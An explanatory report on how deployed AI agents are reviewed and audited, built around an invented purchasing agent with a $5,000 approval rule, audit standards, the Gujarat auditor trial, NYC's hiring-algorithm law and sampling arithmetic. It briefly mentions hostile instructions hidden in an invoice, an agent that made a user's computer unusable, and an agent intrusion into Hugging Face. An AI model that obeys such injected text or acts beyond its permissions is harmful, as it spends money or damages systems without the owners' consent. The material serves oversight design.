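# Internal oversight reviews, external audits and written follow-up for deployed AI systems

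## The parties, the records and the steps of a review

An oversight review is a structured check of whether an organisation, or a unit within it, has followed the rules that apply to it. Internal audit dates from the 1930s as a discipline and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Internal audits of companies that build or run AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

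The reviewer may be a colleague from another part of the organisation, an outside auditor, or an assessor who works on site temporarily. Outsiders' ability to rely on the result depends considerably on who does the review, but all three use the same basic terms.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent

The following case and its figures are invented. A company runs an AI agent that buys supplies for its offices. When an employee asks for forty desk chairs, for example, the agent looks up suppliers, compares quotes, places the order and pays the invoice. Each run from request to payment is called a session, and the agent handles 20,000 sessions a month. The company's one firm rule about money is that a human must approve any payment above $5,000 before it goes out.

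The company buys access to the agent's model from an AI developer rather than training its own. It runs the rest of the agent's software on servers rented from a cloud host.

### From mandate to closure

The reviewed party is the company, or the purchasing department within it. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls this party the "auditee". It also lists an "audit client", meaning whoever asked for the audit. In an internal audit, the client can be the reviewed party itself.

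A review starts from a mandate, which gives the reviewer the right to inspect. For US federal agencies the mandate is a statute, the Inspector General Act of 1978, which gives an inspector general access to all records, reports and other documents that bear on an audit. A private company's reviewer often has a narrower mandate, such as a board decision or a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers that let outsiders see non-public information typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

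The reviewer next needs criteria, which are the requirements they compare what they find against. These can come from laws, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies. In the invented company, the criterion is the $5,000 rule, but even this short rule can be read in more than one way. If the agent pays the same supplier $3,000 twice in one afternoon for a single order, the reviewer needs to know whether that is a payment above $5,000 before counting anything.

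ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Verifiability matters most in practice. A purchasing manager's remark that somebody always approves the large payments becomes useful once the reviewer can check it, for instance against an approval record with a name and a time, and against the bank's record of the payment. Evidence is usually a sample because an audit has limited time and resources, according to the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines. A computer can pick out every payment above $5,000 from 20,000 sessions, but a reviewer is unlikely to have time to read what the agent did in each one.

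The reviewer then compares the evidence with the criteria and records the result as a finding. ISO uses the term for good results as well as bad ones. In the narrower sense that matters for correction, a finding is a written statement, with evidence, that what the reviewer observed departs from a stated requirement. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, divides the traditional finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect, usually followed by a recommendation. For the purchasing agent, the criterion is human approval above $5,000. The condition might be that a $7,200 payment went out without that approval. The cause might be a software update that removed the check for one group of suppliers, and the effect is that money left the company without anyone's consent. The auditor would then recommend restoring the check.

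What happens around the finding varies from one organisation to another. The Department of Labor OIG, the Office of Inspector General that audits the US labour department, publishes an account of its own procedure that shows the usual order:

1. The auditors normally give written notice, though in some circumstances they arrive without any.
2. At an entrance conference they describe the scope, the objectives and the timetable, and discuss their access to records and staff. Management normally provides a working area and names a liaison official.
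3. In the field work they interview staff, observe operations and analyse documents, and they keep management informed of findings as these develop.
4. At an exit conference management hears the preliminary results and can comment on a discussion draft before the auditors issue the formal draft report.
5. The formal draft report, which is not public, goes to the reviewed party with a request for written comments within a specified time. These comments are the response.
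6. The final report contains that response. Where the auditors disagree with it, they give their reasons.
7. The reviewed party carries out the corrective action, the change that removes the problem and its cause.

Closure is the decision that a matter is finished, whoever makes it and on whatever evidence. The Department of Labor OIG calls a recommendation "resolved" when the agency and the auditors agree on an action to correct the problem, and "closed" when the agency has completed that action. Federal rules allow 180 days from the final report to resolve a recommendation. If the two sides cannot agree, a designated official in the department decides. If the invented company promised in March to restore its approval check and installed the new software in June, the recommendation would count as resolved in March and closed in June.

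### What a deployed agent consists of

By Brundage and colleagues' definition, a company deploys an AI system when it makes the system available for direct, economically relevant use by its own staff or by outsiders. The company need not have trained the model. The purchasing company is therefore a deploying organisation, even though customers don't see its agent.

The model is only one part of such an agent. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot pay an invoice by itself. Software around the model assembles its input, passes its output to the right tool and returns the result for the next step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The input includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every use of the agent. The agent acts through tools, such as a web browser, a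 supplier's ordering system or a bank account.

Permissions determine which accounts and credentials the agent may use with those tools, and how much it may spend. They can matter more than any property of the model. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left it unusable.

A reviewer of the purchasing agent would want to know early whether the $5,000 rule is only in the system prompt or is enforced by the payment tool. The two arrangements can look identical from the outside for months. If the rule is only in the prompt, it depends on the model following instructions, which current models do not always do. If the payment tool refuses any larger sum until it is approved, the model's behaviour matters much less.

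An automated monitor is software that checks the agent's work as it happens and raises an alert, or stops an action, when something breaks a rule or looks unusual. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists such monitors among an agent's runtime safeguards and treats logs as a separate component. In the invented company, the monitor compares each payment with the list of approvals. Its alerts and the staff's responses to them are also evidence.

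The activity log is the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions. For the model, Ezell and colleagues include the prompts, outside information such as web page content, the model's written reasoning and its final actions. They want separate logs for the other components, with times and identifiers that let an investigator match entries across the logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a more detailed list of what to record for each tool call. Based on that list, a useful entry for the $7,200 payment would contain the employee's original request, the authority under which the agent acted, the details it sent to the payment tool, the tool's reply and the approval status.

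Many logs contain less than this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats recording permissions as a separate property that a method may or may not have. A log can therefore record everything an agent did without recording what it was allowed to do, and a reviewer needs both to judge compliance.

### Who holds which record

No single party has all of this. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes how, for a cloud-hosted agent, the cloud host runs the machines, the model provider controls the model, other firms run the tools, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) considers the same division from the standpoint of someone an agent has harmed. That person sees the harmful action but cannot tell which account was behind it, while the company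 that sold access to the model has the account in its logs but cannot see the action.

| Party | What it typically holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that sells access to the model | Input, output, time, session and account for each call to the model | The tools, the surrounding software and the effects outside |
| Deploying organisation | System prompt, surrounding software, tool calls, permissions, approvals, monitor alerts | Training records and the inner workings of the model |
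| Cloud host | The machines, storage and network on which the agent runs | The business reason for an action, and whether somebody approved it |
| Outside systems, such as a bank or supplier | Orders, payments, the accounts they came from, network traffic | The instructions behind the action and the model account |

The table describes one common arrangement. A company that runs a model entirely on its own machines leaves no log with a model vendor. When users connect their own accounts to an agent, they may be the only ones who know which settings they chose and which permissions they granted.

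The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a real example of the split. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced the attack, separately discovered anomalous activity on its own side. Chocron and colleagues write that nobody established where the attack had come from until the two investigations connected.

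Records also expire at different times. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A reviewer who arrives in September to examine a payment made in April may well find that the developer has deleted its copy and only the company's own remains.

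European law gives the deploying organisation much the same role. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically, and requires deployers to keep the logs they control. An office purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the invented company's log would mostly depend on its own policy.

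### The model, the deployed system and the procedures

"Reviewing the agent" can mean three different jobs. Gomez and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into model-level, system-level and governance-level work, and the same division applies to companies that only deploy AI systems.

A check of the model tests how it behaves, for example whether the purchasing agent's model still follows the approval rule when a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to pay at once. A check of the deployed system tests whether the access limits, the log and the monitor work in live operation with real invoices. In a check of the organisation's procedures, the reviewer establishes who may raise the $5,000 limit, who reads the monitor's alerts, and who can switch the agent off at weekends.

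Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level results go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways of tricking them keep appearing. In their view, model-level work also costs the most and needs scarce specialists, governance arrangements change slowly and are cheaper to review, and system-level work falls in between. Their ranking is about frontier developers, and they offer no measurements to support it. The order of difficulty is probably similar for the invented company, which also has to review a model that belongs to somebody else.

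A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The purchasing agent's model could pass every test and the $7,200 payment could still go out, because the fault was in the payment tool. The software could also hold every large payment for approval while the approver clicks "yes" without reading. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes proposals for developers, not for companies that only deploy other firms' models, but it adds that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying frontier model had also been audited.

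### Evidence from the party under review

All three jobs are harder because the reviewed party makes, stores and hands over most of the evidence about its agent. The invented company's engineers chose what the log records, its administrators control the storage, and its staff prepare the extract that the reviewer reads. The bank and the model's developer have records that could confirm or contradict parts of that extract, but the reviewer may receive even those through the company. Financial auditors face a version of this problem. The PCAOB (2025), the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, issued guidance on a rule that requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside electronic information they receive through the company. They must first understand where the information came from. The rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.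 For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and they could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the upper two levels not yet feasible.

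## How internal reviews, internal audit and external audits differ

Readers of a review need to know whom the reviewer works for, because the reviewed party supplies most of the evidence about its agent. Suppose three reviewers look into the invented company's unapproved $7,200 payment. In an internal oversight review, a compliance officer who answers to the finance director compares the purchasing department's payments with the $5,000 rule. In an internal audit, an auditor whose unit answers to the board tests whether the approval check works in general. In an external audit, an outside firm examines the same check because a bank wants a conclusion about it before lending the company money.

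A compliance officer doing an internal review, an internal auditor and an outside audit firm may all read the same log and find the same payment. The finance director can stop the compliance officer's review but should not be able to stop the internal audit. The bank will probably rely only on the outside firm's audit.

The table shows the usual arrangements. Particular statutes and contracts depart from them.

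| | Internal oversight review | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Management instruction or internal policy | Charter approved by the board | Statute, regulation or contract |
| Reporting line | Management | Board for audit matters, chief executive for administration | The client, and sometimes a regulator or legislature |
| Who appoints and pays | Management | The board appoints the head of the unit; the organisation pays | Usually the reviewed party, sometimes a public body |
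| Access | Whatever management allows, often broad | In principle all records, staff and premises | Whatever the statute or contract grants |
| Criteria | Internal rules and the law | Internal rules, the law and the risks the board has agreed to accept | A published standard, a law or criteria named in the report |
| Standard of evidence | Often unwritten | Enough for another competent person to reach the same conclusion | Enough for the stated level of assurance |
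| Form of conclusion | Memo or recommendations | Findings and recommendations, often with a rating | Formal conclusion in largely standard wording |
| Readers | Management | Board and senior management | Investors, customers, regulators or the public |
| Liability | Discipline by the employer | Discipline by the employer or the profession | Claims by the client and sometimes by others who relied on the report; loss of licence |

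### Names and definitions

Professional bodies define these checks more precisely than everyday speech does, but they do not all use the same names. Internal auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which set out 15 principles with requirements under each. The institute defines internal auditing as independent, objective assurance and advice meant to improve an organisation's operations. Its standards apply to both individual auditors and the internal audit unit, and the chief audit executive is accountable for the unit.

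Auditors of US federal, state and local programmes use *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of Congress, publishes it. The Yellow Book covers financial audits, attestation engagements (in which an auditor reports on a subject or on somebody else's statement about it) and performance audits. A performance audit objectively analyses how a programme works, measured against criteria, for the people who manage or oversee it. If a government department ran the purchasing agent, a check of the agent's approval rule would most likely be a performance audit. The auditors would need "sufficient, appropriate evidence", which means enough evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable.

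Federal inspectors general also carry out inspections and evaluations. Their council publishes separate standards for this work, the Blue Book, which defines it as a systematic and independent assessment of the design, implementation or results of an agency's operations, programmes or policies. An inspection is hard to tell apart from a performance audit by this definition, but the Blue Book's requirements are shorter and more flexible, so inspectors can often take on a narrow question and finish sooner.

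For audits, the Association of Inspectors General recommends either the Yellow Book or the internal auditors' professional standards, according to Sutphin's training slides, *Yellow Book and Internal Auditing*. An inspector general's office does not fit neatly into one column of the table because its staff work inside the department they check, as internal auditors do, but report to Congress as well as to the head of the department.

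"Review" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In ordinary use it covers any check, but in accounting it means an engagement in which the practitioner does less work than in an audit and offers less assurance. A company that announces an "independent review" of its AI agent may mean either.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A conclusion deserves more confidence when more work supports it. Gomez and colleagues, drawing on the Institute of Internal Auditors, describe assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, has two levels of assurance. They are defined by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

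In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level, so that assurance is high but not absolute, and then gives a positive opinion. For the purchasing agent, the opinion might be that the company complied with its approval rule in all material respects throughout the year.

Compared with a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner in a limited assurance engagement accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion and does less work, though still enough for the result to be meaningful to readers. The practitioner states the conclusion in negative form: based on the work done, nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material departure from the rule. A casual reader may take this as equivalent to a reasonable assurance conclusion, but it can be true even if the practitioner only interviewed two managers and read the policy.

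A reviewer who tests more payments is more likely to find a problem. Suppose that 5% of the invented company's large payments went out without real approval, and that the only way to find out is to ask each approver what they checked. If the reviewer picks 10 payments at random, the chance that all 10 are in order is about 60% (0.95^10). With 60 payments, the chance falls to about 5%. ISAE 3000 prescribes neither number and leaves the choice of procedures to the practitioner's judgement, so a reviewer who tested 10 payments and one who tested 60 could both truthfully report that they found nothing wrong.

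The level of assurance also doesn't depend on who does the work. For example, an internal auditor can test 60 payments while an outside firm tests 10. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI developers, but these are a separate scale.

### The three lines

Companies commonly use the "three lines" model to decide which of their own people should check what. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020, revising the older "three lines of defence" model.

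The first line consists of the people who do the work and manage its risks day to day, which in the invented company means the purchasing department and the engineers who maintain its agent. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as compliance, risk and security, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. It includes the compliance officer and most internal oversight reviews. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance about the work of the other two. External auditors are outside all three lines.

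A weakness of the second line is that its reviewers may have a stake in what they find. In the example, the compliance officer may have helped write the $5,000 rule and choose the monitor that should have caught the $7,200 payment. Reporting that the monitor does not work would then call the officer's own judgement into question. The report would also go first to the finance director, who may have promised the board savings from the agent. Even without bad faith, the officer could decide that a problem is too small to write up.

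Internal auditors are supposed to be free of both pressures. They do not run the controls they examine, and the chief audit executive can go directly to the board. The profession has long defined independence as freedom from conditions that threaten its ability to work without bias. It usually tries to secure that independence through reporting lines to both senior management and the board.

This puts internal audit between the other two kinds of check. Internal auditors share an employer with the people they review, as the compliance officer does, and they know the systems and can easily ask questions in person. But they work to published professional standards, like the outside firm, and do not take their conclusions from the managers under review. They are only as independent as the board, however. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett, who doubted how far an internal audit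 unit could remain truly independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Reporting directly to the board gives an internal auditor little protection if the founder also dominates the board.

Internal auditors may be employed by an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues distinguish an in-house team, a fully outsourced function and a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. All three work for the board. An outsourced team may find it easier to resist pressure from the company's staff, but the company has to show sensitive information to more people. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement for AI developers, partly because the internal executive can keep the most sensitive material within a smaller group.

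### What insiders and outsiders each do better

The strongest argument for internal audit is that, by design, it has unrestricted access to the organisation's information. Gomez and colleagues expect this to support deeper and more continuous checks than most external arrangements can. They group the information an auditor might want into structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (such as system documentation), operational (such as incident records and staff interviews) and technical (such as logs and code). An outsider often receives the policies first and has to negotiate for the rest, while an insider may already have heard from colleagues about a problem such as a faulty software update.

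Timing matters just as much for a system that changes every few weeks. If engineers plan to change the company's payment tool on Thursday, an internal reviewer can look at the change on Wednesday. An outside firm that audits the tool every spring may find that the version it tested is no longer in use by summer. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

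Some evidence from finance suggests that insiders can also be the more accurate judges when their unit does not have to win business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. One agency is a narrow basis for a general rule, but the result counts against the idea that every internal check is a formality.

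Outsiders have less reason to be lenient with the people they review. The outside firm's staff do not need the purchasing manager's goodwill, and the finance director does not decide on their promotion. They can also give third parties a conclusion they have grounds to believe, which no insider can do. The bank cannot read the agent's log, and the company would be unwise to publish it, since it contains prices, account details and probably the weak points of the payment system. An outside auditor can read the log and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues make the same argument for AI developers, because publishing everything would expose legitimate secrets and outsiders are right to distrust companies' assessments of themselves.

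Outside auditors are more credible when they are liable for false reports. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may carry out these audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Without such a body, an outside firm that approves a faulty control mainly risks its reputation and any payment it owes under its contract.

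These advantages all depend on the outsider being independent, but in most audit markets the reviewed party chooses the auditor and pays them. A strict auditor may lose the client to a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on two rating agencies that assessed the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake. Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, even if they mean to.

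Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The best experimental evidence is about payment, although it comes from factories and not from AI.

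### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the reviewed party no longer picks and pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. An audit firm visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

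The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant hired and paid the firm, and the prices appeared too low for a proper audit. Plants that reported a payment said they had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably kept their prices low by skipping some of the measurements and making up the figures.

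The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in the treatment group, and the other 240 carried on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
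- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot in the plant and without warning. Half of these "back-checks" took place within 10 days of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

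Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, in which plants hired their own auditors, without telling the auditors beforehand. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

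In the treatment group, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, but they did not disappear. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of treated plants in the band just below the limit, although back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 15 of them in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Differences in skill or honesty between firms cannot easily explain that result.

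The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour where the owner had reason to expect a penalty. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

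Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Reported pollution jumped in the treatment group just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this comparison was not randomised. They reason that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, a plant could still look for an auditor known to be lenient, and without back-checks a better-paid auditor could take the money and report as before. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that the engineering colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300.

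The trial supports only cautious conclusions about AI. Every plant had an external auditor, so the results cannot show whether external auditors do better than internal ones. The back-checks also relied on a physical quantity that two teams could measure with the same equipment a few days apart, while a second reviewer of the purchasing agent would usually have to reread the company's own log. The bank's payment records would be a better back-check, but they would not show whether anybody had approved a payment. Gujarat's regulator also had numerical limits for each pollutant and the power to shut a plant down, while many reviewers of AI agents have no comparable limits or powers.

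Random assignment might also work less well where an auditor needs months to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases and give financial auditing as their example. A company with dozens of agents and its own software around them would probably be another. Even so, the trial shows that certified outside auditors can file false reports on a large scale when the companies they audit hire them, and that the same audit firms can report much more truthfully under different terms.

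### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, a case closer to AI, covers hiring and promotion tools that use machine learning or similar methods to replace or substantially assist human judgement. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and job candidates or employees have received certain notices.

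The employer hires the bias auditor, as the plants in Gujarat hired theirs, although the law requires the auditor to be independent. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool selected 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the ratio for women would be 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The employer posts a summary on its website. The city department enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

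In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

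Both reviewers were outside public bodies that the companies neither chose nor paid, so the gap cannot come from the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat. The state auditors traced it to the way the department worked. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these checks but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company might have broken the law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had acknowledged its limited technical expertise and had an arrangement with that office for this kind of help.

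The figure of 17 counts potential issues that the department would still have to establish with the employers, so it does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The Comptroller's staff also had some reason to look hard for problems, because a long list of ones the department missed would make their audit report stronger. But even if half of the issues turned out to be harmless, the department would have missed most of the real ones.

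The state auditors' second review served the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. Without it, one problem among 32 companies could have been mistaken for good compliance. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but these were no more reliable as a source of information. It received very few, and when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department.

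Neither count covers employers that publish nothing. National Law Review notes that the law often depends on employers recognising that it applies to them and posting the required material. A company that wrongly decides its software is not covered will post no bias audit, and a reviewer who only reads websites cannot tell it apart from a company that uses no such software.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the department's commitments include written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations would give its reviewers more to examine than the documents that employers choose to post. The department has also begun to hire the expertise it lacked. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the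 department announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build its cases.

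## How an on-site review is carried out, and who chooses what is examined

During an on-site visit, reviewers spend a few days with the people under review, question them, watch them work and read their files. They see more than the New York department saw on employers' websites, but much of it still reaches them through the reviewed party, which may know the date in advance, prepare the documents, suggest whom to interview and sometimes pick the records.

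Two sets of US government procedures show how such visits work. *The Inspector General Program Intelligence Oversight Guide* (August 2009) is a manual for military inspectors who check whether intelligence staff follow the rules that protect Americans' privacy. Its examples come from the Marine Corps, and practice may have changed since it was published. The Army has its own guide for these inspections, according to the Virginia National Guard's *Office of the Inspector General*.

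The other procedure belongs to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the programme for protecting classified information that federal agencies release to contractors. Section 2004.12 of the programme's federal rules sets out ISOO's power to make on-site reviews (eCFR, *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)*, 2018).

### Authority and scope

In the military procedure, a commander orders the inspection, may ask for an update halfway through, and approves the results. The report is a draft until then. The inspectors are therefore independent of the intelligence section they visit, but not of the commander above it.

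ISOO's authority comes from an executive order, so the agencies it visits cannot withdraw that authority. The office may review an agency's policies on a routine visit, when a possible problem comes to its attention, or after a change in national policy. It also uses complaints and information from an advisory committee, and it reports its findings to the responsible agency. Section 2004.12 sets no notice period or deadline for a reply, so the agency can negotiate both.

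The reviewed party influences the scope mainly through what it declares. The U.S. Army's *Army IO Checklist* (2007) includes the question of whether each inspector general has identified every intelligence component subject to inspection. Inspectors are unlikely to visit a unit that nobody has listed. Similarly, if the invented company's warehouse ran a second copy of the purchasing agent under another name, a reviewer could inspect the office agent thoroughly and learn nothing about the warehouse copy.

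Leaders can also stop the visits. The Department of Defense has had an office for overseeing its intelligence activities since 1982, set up after abuses that included intercepting civil rights protesters' communications. GAO's *DOD Intelligence* (2024) reports that the office stopped inspecting individual components in 2022 in favour of department-wide assessments of selected topics. GAO warned that the department would rely more on the components' own oversight and might have fewer chances to identify improper activities. It also criticised how the office tracked earlier recommendations. The office then reversed its decision to suspend inspections. It carried out 34 visits, inspections and assessments in 2024 and 24 in 2025, though some of these were visits to assist staff.

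### Notice, documents and the opening meeting

Reviewers usually announce a visit in advance because they need a room, access to systems, and the people who know those systems to be available. A sample briefing in the military guide includes the promise "No surprises!"

The reviewed party can use the time before the visit to hold overdue training, write a missing procedure or put a file in order. Some of this is useful, since training prompted by an inspection still trains people. However, the reviewers may mistake the organisation at its best for its normal state. With two weeks' notice, the invented company could repair the agent's approval check. A reviewer who tried a $7,200 payment would then see the software hold it for approval, and would need the software's change history to learn that the check was repaired after the visit was announced.

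The document request lists what the reviewers want to read, and its wording matters because the reviewed party interprets it. If the reviewers ask for "the approval records for large payments", the purchasing department can answer honestly and completely without revealing the $7,200 payment, because it has none. A request for all payments above $5,000, with any approvals attached, would reveal it.

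Inspectors can also learn more from some documents than from others. In the military guide's sample inspection, inspectors confirm that the unit has the required regulations, a signed appointment for its oversight officer and a written procedure. A unit can have all of these and still ignore them. The training records are more informative because they show that the share of trained staff fell from 80% to 60% in three months.

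At the opening meeting, the reviewed party influences the review mainly by choosing the liaison. A good liaison saves everyone days of work, but also learns which records the reviewers want and whom they plan to question. The reviewers can depend less on the liaison if they arrange at the meeting to have their own read-only account for the agent's log. It also helps to know who is responsible if access fails. A U.S. Army regulation on intelligence activities, for example, makes commanders responsible for giving oversight personnel access.

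### Interviews and observation

Military inspectors interview people individually and hold group discussions called "sensing sessions". In the guide's example, they hold separate sessions for junior enlisted troops and senior non-commissioned officers. They ask the junior group to explain whom the privacy rules protect, and check whether the senior group knows the name of the oversight officer. Separate sessions let junior troops talk without their superiors in the room, although their colleagues still hear what they say.

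Some reviewers work from standard questions. A report by the Information Security Oversight Office (2003) has one appendix of survey questions and another of on-site interview questions. Standard questions make answers from different sites easier to compare, but staff can rehearse their answers once the questions are public.

The reviewed party can influence interviews by deciding who is available, who sits in and what staff hear beforehand. In the invented company, the purchasing manager might offer the engineer who designed the approval check. That engineer can explain how the check should work, but reviewers would learn more about how it is used from the person who approves forty payments on a Friday afternoon. To limit this influence, reviewers can choose names from a staff list, speak to people alone and include somebody who has recently left the team.

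Observation has a similar weakness, because people who know a reviewer is watching tend to take more care. An approver who normally clicks "yes" after three seconds may spend two minutes on each invoice during the visit. Log times from before the visit would show the usual pace. If the reviewer asks to watch the agent, the company may demonstrate a test copy, and the reviewer then has to confirm that the copy has the same permissions and software as the live agent.

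Good notes make it possible to check all this later. The military guide requires a separate written entry for each interview, group session, document and event. An entry may contain raw information, a summary, analysis and the inspector's opinion. The trip reports name the people who spoke so the team can return to them, and inspectors protect those names from outside release. The team also meets at the end of each day to compare findings.

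### Sampling the records

In the military guide's sample briefing, the inspectors report no violations on the unit's shared drive or on the three of its ten hard drives that they examined. If one of the ten had contained prohibited material, a random choice of three would have had a 30% chance of including it. The slide does not record how the inspectors chose the three. If the unit offered them, the chance could have been lower.

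The same arithmetic works for the purchasing agent. Suppose that the reviewer has a complete list of the month's 20,000 sessions, that 20 of them broke the approval rule, and that the reviewer always recognises a breach on reading the record. Let N be the number of sessions on the list, K the number that broke the rule and n the number the reviewer draws at random. The probability of finding at least one breach is:

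P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no breach. The approximation on the right is easier to follow. Each bad session has a 1.5% chance (300/20,000) of being included in a sample of 300 and a 98.5% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.985^20, or 74%, so the reviewer has a 26% chance of finding at least one.

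A sample of 1,000 raises the probability to about 64%, and a sample of 2,000 to about 88%. The reviewer needs about 2,800 sessions to reach 95%, and would still expect to see only about three of the 20 breaches. A clean sample of 300 also does not rule out a much higher breach rate. If there had been 200 breaches, 1% of all sessions, the sample would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time.

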